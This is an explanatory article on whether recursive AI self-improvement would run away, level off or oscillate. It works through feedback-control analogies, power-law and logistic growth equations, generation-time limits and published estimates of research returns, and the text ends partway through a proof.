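# Intelligence explosion or oscillation: open-loop and closed-loop self-improvement in AI

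## What do "open-loop" and "closed-loop" mean for self-improving AI?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, and capability soon far exceeds the human level. The best-known argument for it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

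The definition guarantees one improvement, since a machine that beats every human designer can beat the best human design. It does not guarantee that the next improvement will be as large or come as soon, because the new machine may be harder to improve on than the old one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note to that essay, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. "Explosive" there meant only far faster than anything yet seen in any science. Good's dates were wrong (a guess of 1978 in the earlier essay, and "more probable than not" within the twentieth century in the later one), but this does not undermine the argument,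 which starts only once an ultraintelligent machine exists.

The current name for the mechanism is recursive self-improvement: AI systems do some or all of the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system takes on part of AI research, such as writing code, proposing experiments or analysing results.
2. The results go into a successor system, which the laboratory trains and tests.
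3. The successor does the same kind of research better, faster or more cheaply.
4. Other things being equal, it contributes more to the next system than its predecessor contributed to it.

Ordinary automation stops short of step 3. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) illustrates the distinction with agents that already speed up the training and running of AI models. These agents make their products more efficient, but not the research process behind them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses a similar test, based on whether the means of improvement also improve. In the campaign it describes, a human team still oversaw the automated layers, so the system was not fully self-improving.

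Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The most workable answer is in Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which treats the self as the whole research system, including the AI models, the laboratories, the computing equipment and any human researchers who still take part. On that view, recursive self-improvement can begin long before any AI system works alone.

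### A microphone and a thermostat

Feedback occurs when the output of a process returns and influences the process. When a microphone is too close to the loudspeaker it feeds, it picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier boosts it, and the speaker plays it back louder. This repeats until the system howls. Engineers call feedback that enlarges a change positive feedback, and the howl is the standard example, used in *Positive Feedback*, a glossary entry from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The change can be harmful, and it can be a decrease. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopaedia of systems theory, lists bankruptcy and economic depression alongside chain reactions and compound interest.

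Most microphones do not howl, because the sound gets quieter with each trip around the loop. If each trip returns the sound at 0.9 times its previous loudness, about a third of it is left after ten trips, and it dies away. If each trip returns it at 1.1 times, it is 2.6 times as loud after ten trips. The feedback is positive in both cases, but the gain, the factor by which one trip multiplies the signal, is different. Burtsev makes the equivalent point about research. An improvement in AI can help produce the next one and still have less and less effect from one development cycle to the next, if research gets harder faster than AI makes it easier.

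John von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reproduces passages in which he argued that below a critical size each machine makes a simpler one, while above it the process "can become explosive". So evidence that AI helps to build AI does not settle whether self-improvement will become explosive.

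A thermostat works the other way round. It turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when the room is too warm. This is negative feedback, because the response always opposes the error. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, gives the example of a house where it is 50°F outside and the thermostat's setting jumps from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace warms the room until the temperature slightly overshoots 65°F, then shuts off. The room cools until it is slightly below 65°F, and the furnace starts again. The temperature keeps cycling around 65°F for as long as the system runs, so negative feedback can keep a quantity near a target without making it settle there.

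### Which loop is closed?

Control engineers call a controller open-loop if it ignores the output it is controlling, and closed-loop if it measures that output and uses the measurement. An open-loop cruise control sets the throttle at the angle that gives 65 mph on a flat road and leaves it there, so the car slows to 60 on a 1% slope. A closed-loop version reads the speedometer and adjusts the throttle. With the textbook's numbers, the same slope then slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour.

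FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, calls a system closed-loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle, and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. By this definition, a closed loop doesn't have to be stable. A microphone that howls because it picks up its own amplified sound is part of a closed loop, and badly chosen feedback can destabilise a system that would have been stable without it.

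Calling an intelligence explosion "open-loop" contradicts the engineer's definition. Good's machine uses its own capability to produce more capability, which makes it a closed loop with positive feedback and high gain. The open-loop case would be a tamer process, such as a laboratory whose researchers never used AI in their work, so that progress depended only on human effort and money.

AI researchers also use "closed loop" to mean a cycle of research work that runs without people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and classified the methods by who checks an improvement. A person may review every change, or may only audit the results of an automatic test. In a closed loop, as the survey defines it, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. The survey connects this to "closing the loop", a phrase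 that an essay by the AI company Anthropic uses for agents that design and train their own successors. The phrase is common in the industry. Richard Socher, the head of the search company You.com, spoke of automating the scientific method "if you can close that loop in a correct way", as reported in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

Burtsev uses "closure" in yet another sense, to mean the share of AI's potential contribution that survives testing and integration and reaches the successor system. A laboratory full of people that absorbs AI-generated work efficiently can have higher closure than a fully autonomous one whose output mostly fails evaluation.

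From here on, self-improvement is open-loop if no restraining feedback grows with capability, and closed-loop if a restraining feedback regulates it and strengthens as capability rises. Both cases include the amplifying loop, in which better AI does better AI research, so the terms describe only the restraining loop. These definitions are not standard in AI or control engineering, and they conflict with both of the usages above, so a reader who sees either term elsewhere will need to check which loop the writer means.

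Under this definition, the presence of people does not by itself determine whether a loop is open or closed. A company with no human reviewers would still be in a closed loop if each new system needed so much more computing power than the last that progress slowed. The loop could be open even with a reviewer on every change, if the reviewers used AI to approve work as fast as it arrived. A fixed obstacle, such as a tax that took a tenth of research spending at every level of capability, would slow the process without regulating it. Even a restraint that grows with capability can be outweighed if the amplification grows faster.

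### Runaway, levelling off, oscillation

In a runaway, each gain makes the next come faster, and nothing stops the process before capability is far above the human level. An open loop permits this but does not ensure it, because weak amplification gives only gradual progress even when nothing opposes it. Depending on the equation used to model it, a runaway curve either reaches infinity at a definite date or just keeps getting steeper. No real quantity becomes infinite. A howling loudspeaker gets no louder than its amplifier can drive it, and a runaway in AI would also meet some limit. Those who predict a runaway claim that this limit is too remote to stop the growth before AI far exceeds the human level.

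Capability levels off if the restraint strengthens until it cancels the growth. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the example of a universe with a finite number of useful facts to discover. Knowledge grows exponentially at first, then slows towards a ceiling as the remaining facts get harder to find. Burtsev's model contains a version of this for AI, in which a period of real self-amplification ends as one approach to research nears exhaustion, though a major scientific advance might extend it. The early part of a levelling-off path is therefore hard to tell from runaway growth. The ceiling could be below the best human researchers or far beyond them, so knowing that capability will level off is not very reassuring without an estimate of where.

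Capability can oscillate when the restraint arrives late. It overshoots the level at which the restraint would have balanced growth, the restraint then drives it back below that level, and it climbs again as the restraint eases. The swings may shrink until capability settles, or they may continue indefinitely, like the temperature in the house. The Singularity literature has a precedent in a model by Hamacher, which Sandberg describes. The model borrows from economics the idea that the quantity of a product on sale sets its price, which then determines how much producers supply in the next round. Depending on the shapes of supply and demand, the market settles, cycles forever, or moves chaotically.

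The thermostat comparison is imperfect because a house loses heat whenever the furnace is off, while a trained AI model keeps its abilities when research stops, since the file is still there. Capability falls only if something removes it, such as if a company withdraws its systems, computing power goes elsewhere, or bad training data makes successor models worse. Without some such loss, a delayed restraint would make the *pace* of progress rise and fall while capability increased in steps, which is a much weaker claim than that capability itself oscillates.

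### What would count as a Singularity

Zhang and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the end state. But many writers use "Singularity" in senses that don't require an explosion. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. The right-hand column below is an inference from those definitions and is not part of Sandberg's list.

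| Meaning of "Singularity" | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology | Sustained acceleration, which need not come from AI |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | An amplifying loop, of any strength |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | A runaway |
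| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes into existence | A threshold |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | A threshold, or merely chaotic behaviour |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation | A threshold |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Accelerating growth that then breaks down |
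| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | A ceiling |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | A runaway of the most extreme kind |

Only two meanings of "Singularity", the intelligence explosion and infinite progress, strictly require a runaway, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The inflexion-point meaning is nearly the opposite, since it places the Singularity when growth begins to slow.

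The threshold meanings separate the Singularity most clearly from the explosion. In the plainest case, Sandberg's "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If humans stand at 100 on some scale and machines at 10, and machines gain 5 points a year, they draw level in 18 years, and progress is no faster in that year than in any other. Sandberg adds that the takeover may still feel sudden, because people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Vinge (1993) also leans towards a threshold meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the term popular, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge expected very rapid progress as well, but this wording makes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the essential part.

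A path that levels off can therefore still bring a Singularity if its ceiling is high enough. Burtsev's reference scenario sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. Artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across a specified set of tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence is at 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, but a curve that flattens out just below 1 passes both thresholds. Burtsev dates each arrival by the first crossing, which is unambiguous because capability never falls in the model. On an oscillating path, capability could pass the superintelligence threshold, drop back and pass it again, so a forecaster would have to specify whether the Singularity arrives at the first crossing or only once capability stays above the threshold.

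## When would self-improvement run away?

Whether self-improvement runs away depends, as with the microphone, on the gain of the loop. In AI, that is how much faster research goes when the systems doing it get better. The simplest model puts this in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, better AI does not speed up progress. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and if p is 2, it quadruples it. The exponent is a net figure, because anything that makes research harder as capability rises lowers p.

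### Below, at and above 1

Dividing both sides by A^p and adding up over time gives, for every p except 1:

A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

where A0 is capability at the start and t is the time since then. If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises at a steady rate and capability grows as a power of time: in a straight line at p = 0, and with the square of time at p = 0.5. Growth never stops, but (for any p below 1) each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 1 the solution is the exponential A = A0e^(kt), and every doubling takes equally long.

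Above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the right-hand side falls steadily until it hits zero. The left-hand side is now 1 divided by A^(p−1), which can only be zero if A is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for t gives the date at which this happens:

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This is the finite-time singularity. With A0 = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, p = 1.5 gives t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years, and p = 1.1 gives t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years. At p = 1 the denominator is zero, so there is no finite t*.

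| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 5.08 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | 9.31 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 19 | 33.1 | 13,360 | 10 trillion | – |

After one year the fastest curve is only 14% above the slowest, although the fastest will reach infinity three years later and the slowest will never even grow exponentially. The date of the singularity, t*, is very sensitive to p near the threshold. Lowering p from 1.1 to 1.05 moves t* from 20 years to 40, and at 1.01 it is 200 years. The pace k matters less, because doubling it halves t* but cannot create a singularity when p is too low for one.

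A quantity that is finite at every moment before a fixed date can become infinite by that date because its doubling time keeps shrinking. At p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings fit into four years, just as the infinite series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1.

### Getting p from research data

Nobody can observe p directly, so economists build it up from two quantities that they can try to estimate. The usual starting point is a model of research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

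dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, so at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many people to double the output. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the existing total. With a constant number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

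AI changes the result because the researchers are now part of the technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let a fixed stock of computers, C, run the AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

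dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the ratio λ/β instead, and calls it the returns to software research. The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so it has the same threshold as p. It doesn't carry the same information, though. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, returns are 1.2 and p is 1.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, returns are again 1.2 but p is only 1.05, and for the same k the singularity comes in 40 years rather than 20. (The literature is confusing here, because Ord writes r for p while Forethought writes r for λ/β.)

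The ratio is useful because it corresponds to something in historical data, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Forethought explains the threshold with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers take 3 months to write the next 6 papers, four researchers take 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, later ones get shorter and shorter, and the entire infinite series takes 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs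 less than twice as much work as the one before.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The estimates are based on past human research, on the assumption that AI researchers will face the same returns.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range or caveat |
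|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how little training data is needed |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Less relevant to current AI |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 | Less relevant to current AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The field with the best data |

Erdil and colleagues estimate returns of 0.825 for chess, the field with the best data. A figure below 1 is a little worrying for the explosive view. They also warn against the common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research effort. In chess, this probably overestimates returns by a lot. Forethought used the shortcut for algorithms in general, dividing 28% annual improvement by roughly 7% annual growth in programmers and computer science degrees. It got about 4, and advised readers to be especially skeptical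 of this estimate.

For language models, the answer depends on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted published papers on language processing and estimated returns with a 90% range entirely above 1. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 a year (on a natural-log scale, where 0.69 is a doubling), staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, returns come to about 0.96. Neither measure is very good, because the paper count misses ideas borrowed from other branches of AI and the OpenAI figures miss everything the company learned from outside.

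Forethought's best guess for AI software is returns of 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the estimates in the table. Forethought raised its guess because the historical estimates mostly measure how much less computing power existing abilities need, and leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing, since past researchers had more of it every year. Ho and Whitfill make a larger correction for the same problem, dividing all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

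These ranges leave the main question open. If λ is 0.5, for example, returns of 0.5 imply p = 0.5 and returns of 2 imply p = 1.25. With k = 0.5 a year, the lower value of p gives no singularity and the higher one gives a singularity in eight years. The studies also measure something different from what people mean by an intelligence explosion. A rise in efficiency lets the computers run more AI researchers of the same quality, and Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but nobody has a good estimate of how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth.

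### Faster than exponential, with no final date

In the power-law model, growth that is even slightly faster than exponential has a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the model's formula and isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth.

Suppose that the speed of progress is some other function of capability, f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of all the steps:

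t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this sum is finite, capability has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, or progress stalls. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the sum is exactly 1. For f(A) = A, the sum is a logarithm, which grows without limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

When f(A) = A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A grows. The time taken to reach a level A depends on log(log A), which also has no limit, although it grows very slowly (with natural logarithms, it is only 5.4 when A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The solution is a double exponential, A = A0^(e^t). Starting from 10, capability is 523 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two, and over 10^20 after three.

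Ord's example of how research could follow that equation is a population of A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the population. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for much the same reason, and also thought that infinite knowledge in a finite world made no sense. Ord concedes that the zone is narrow. Growth would fall below it if there were some crowding or if ideas got harder to find, and f(A) = A(log A)² is already fast enough for a singularity.

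Moravec (1999) came close to finding this boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his model, the world's knowledge, W, grows at a rate of 1 + V, where 1 is a steady human contribution and V is the contribution of computers. If each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, there is a singularity. Moravec thought this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. With V = W, growth is only exponential. With V = W², the solution is W = tan(t), which reaches infinity when t is π/2. This surprised Moravec, who could not solve the equations between V = W and V = W². The blow-up condition covers these cases. It shows that V = W log W gives no singularity, but W raised to any power above 1 does.

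### A loop has to finish before it can start again

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, an AI system cannot contribute to research until it has been trained, so each trip around the loop takes time, called the generation time. This delay makes a singularity much harder to get.

If dA/dt = A², with A0 = 1 and time in years, the formula for t* gives infinite capability after exactly one year. If the gain of A² instead arrives all at once at the end of each year, when the successor system is ready, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but it has no singularity. Neither does any other loop with a fixed generation time, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

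A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves a theorem with two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. The generation times must shrink so fast that all of them together add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains in capability, added up over all generations, must have no upper limit.

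If both hold, capability passes every finite level before the total time is up. If either fails, it doesn't.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord describes, is the clearest example of the Zeno condition. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI takes over the research needed to keep this going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes half a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed becomes infinite.

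In this model, the tenth doubling has to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, including the time to design and manufacture new chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and any minimum, even one second, would rule out a singularity in the strict sense.

Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity. If the first generation takes 1 year, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord points out that there is then no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 101 years, and capability reaches infinity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it. So how fast the loop speeds up matters far more for a singularity than how much each generation improves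 capability. In a later version of the model, Moravec found that generation times shrink fast enough if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is unusual in the continuous equations, but strong feedback normally produces it when generations take time. The lack of a singularity is little reassurance, since a rise from 1 to over 3 million in five years would be a runaway by any ordinary standard. Ord adds that even if the growth curve kept the same shape, the process could be dangerous if it ran ten times as fast, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

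### Does an improvement reproduce itself?

A fixed delay rules out a singularity, but it does not decide whether improvements grow or fade as they go around the loop. Burtsev addresses this with a reproduction number, which works like the number of new infections that each infection causes in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration. The hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1.

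Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path. It then faces harder problems, which immediately slow it down in proportion to σ. After a delay τ, its better AI speeds up research in proportion to χa. The lead stays constant if these two effects are equal, so the threshold is χa = σ. The threshold doesn't depend on the delay, because a constant lead is the same now as it was τ ago. It doesn't depend on the speed of progress either, since that multiplies both effects. A company that doubles its spending may therefore progress much faster without getting any closer to self-amplification.

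The delay does slow the growth of a lead when R is above 1, because today's help comes from an earlier, smaller lead. For example, if R = 1.5 and the product of hardening and the speed of progress is 1 a year, the lead in Burtsev's equation doubles every 1.4 years with no delay, every 2.4 years with a delay of six months, and every 3.3 years with a delay of a year. A longer delay would slow the lead further, but not stop it from growing.

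More research effort can offset only some of this. As the speed of progress increases, the growth rate of the lead approaches (ln R)/τ, so the lead can grow by at most a factor of R per trip around the loop. With R = 1.5 and a six-month delay, the lead cannot double in less than about ten months, however much the company spends. Faster growth requires a shorter development cycle or a higher R.

The reproduction number is closely related to the economists' returns figure. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If the delay is zero and a, χ and σ stay constant, converting back to an ordinary scale turns the model into the power law with p = 1 + χa − σ. The term χa then corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R corresponds to λ/β. Burtsev's version has the advantage of letting a, χ and σ change as AI improves. In one of the illustrative scenarios, R starts at 0.75, briefly rises just above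 the threshold of 1, to about 1.06, as more AI-generated work reaches successor systems, and then falls below 1 again as research gets harder.

AI can speed up research a good deal even when R is below 1 and there is no self-amplification. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still brings the illustrative threshold for superintelligence forward from 96 years to 74. The dates themselves mean little because the inputs are assumptions.

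Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.5 to the other's progress. Neither would amplify its own gains alone, but the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Estimates for a single company, such as those based on OpenAI's staff and computers, could miss this effect.

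### Self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold without assuming a particular formula. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. For this to happen, a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms must increase the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity.

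The response has two parts. Existing algorithms directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The strength of this second part, the loop, is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. In Jones's model, the direct part is 1 − β and the loop contributes λ. Their sum is 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again that p is above 1.

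An elasticity above 1 is a condition for acceleration and does not guarantee a singularity. In the equation with A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1. Acceleration is the more useful test of whether AI would run away in the ordinary sense, but it has to last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part dominates the cost. If two parts each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double.

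"Intelligence explosion or oscillation" also separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could make training cheaper at an accelerating rate while its usefulness in most other work rose slowly. But more capable AI also earns money that can buy more computers and data, which adds further loops. A research loop that falls short of 1 could then be part of an economy-wide loop that exceeds it, though probably a slower one.

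To test the condition against data, they rewrite it as a product of three numbers that must be greater than 1:

- The first is the return to research. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The second is how much research productivity rises with AI capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.
- The third is how much capability rises with the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate it at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

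The missing number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The observed figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the reported gain is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

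That conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but it is fragile. The 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the current figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain, and it was estimated by dividing growth rates, the shortcut that overestimated returns in chess. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true figure is tenfold and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15% a point to about 7%, which the reported 9% would already exceed. If the true figure is 1.5-fold, the required gain rises to more than 40%.

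## When would it level off, and when would it oscillate?

Even if self-improvement ran away, it would eventually meet some limit. Whether it then levelled off or oscillated would depend on what restrained it, and especially on how quickly that restraint took effect.

### Growth towards a ceiling

The simplest restraint strengthens in step with capability and acts at once. Adding it to exponential growth gives the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed for populations in 1836:

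dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

Here g is the growth rate while capability is low, and K is the ceiling. When A reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The solution, as Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, shows, is equivalent to

A = K / (1 + (K/A0 − 1)e^(−gt))

With A0 = 1, K = 100 and g = 0.5 a year, capability is 6.9 after four years, against 7.4 for an exponential with no ceiling. Capability reaches 50 after about nine years, when the exponential is at 99, and 95 after 15 years, when the exponential is at 1,800.

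The same restraint can stop a much more explosive process. Take dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K), with A0 = 1, K = 1,000 and time in years. Capability takes almost 11 months to rise from 1 to 10, a little over five weeks to go from 10 to 500, and about two more days to reach 99% of the ceiling. Without the ceiling, it would become infinite after exactly one year. The equation without a ceiling therefore predicts the date of the jump almost correctly and is wrong only about its height. This is why Ord thinks such an equation could still be a good model of an intelligence explosion. It might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability.

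In the power-law model, p falls as research gets harder, but growth never stops, so there is no ceiling. Ord regards this as a by-product of the formula. More flexible equations subtract a restraining term that starts near zero and eventually cancels the growth, which sets the ceiling.

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling:

| Where the ceiling comes from | Why growth would stop there |
|---|---|
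| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot predict some chaotic systems |
| Resources | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on |
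| Training data | Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so the data leave it out |
| The starting AI | Weaknesses in the first system may stall the process before any other limit matters |

These ceilings could be at very different heights, and some can move. A new type of chip would raise the hardware ceiling, but the ceiling on intelligence itself is fixed. Ord warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume that only the limit on intelligence matters, and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped because it ran out of training data would produce an AI with much more uneven abilities.

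If new approaches keep raising the ceiling, capability could grow in several bursts, each followed by a plateau. Burtsev also mentions this possibility.

### A minimum generation time

The speed of growth can have a limit too. In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because factories need at least that long to make new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would take three weeks without the limit, but it and every later doubling take a month.

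The singularity disappears. At the end of the fourth year, when it would have occurred, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and growth has settled into a steady exponential, with speed doubling every month. That is still a factor of 4,096 a year, so by the end of the fifth year computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

Growth is exponential here because every generation still doubles the speed. With the same floor, growth would be linear if each generation added only a fixed amount, and still faster than exponential if each generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last.

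The loops that could improve AI take from seconds to decades, and Ord expects each to have its own minimum time. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Developing better methods for a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

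Putting the two limits together, Ord describes an explosion in phases:

- In phase 0, human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the research and generation times shrink. The growth rate itself rises, so the curve is steeper than an exponential.
- In phase 2, generation times are as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
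- In phase 3, capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

Fitting a finite-time singularity to phase 1 would give a date for infinite growth, but growth would stay finite because the generation time stops shrinking before then. Ord offers this as a plausible sequence, not a forecast, and it depends on each generation improving capability by a constant factor.

### Why these equations cannot oscillate

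Capability never falls in any of the examples so far. This isn't because the restraints are too weak. No equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) can produce an oscillation, whatever function f is, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that capability rises through some level, say 50, and later falls back through it.
2. On the way up, its speed at 50 is positive, so f(50) is a positive number.
3. On the way down, its speed at 50 cannot be positive, so f(50) is zero or negative.
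4. But f(50) is one fixed number, so steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

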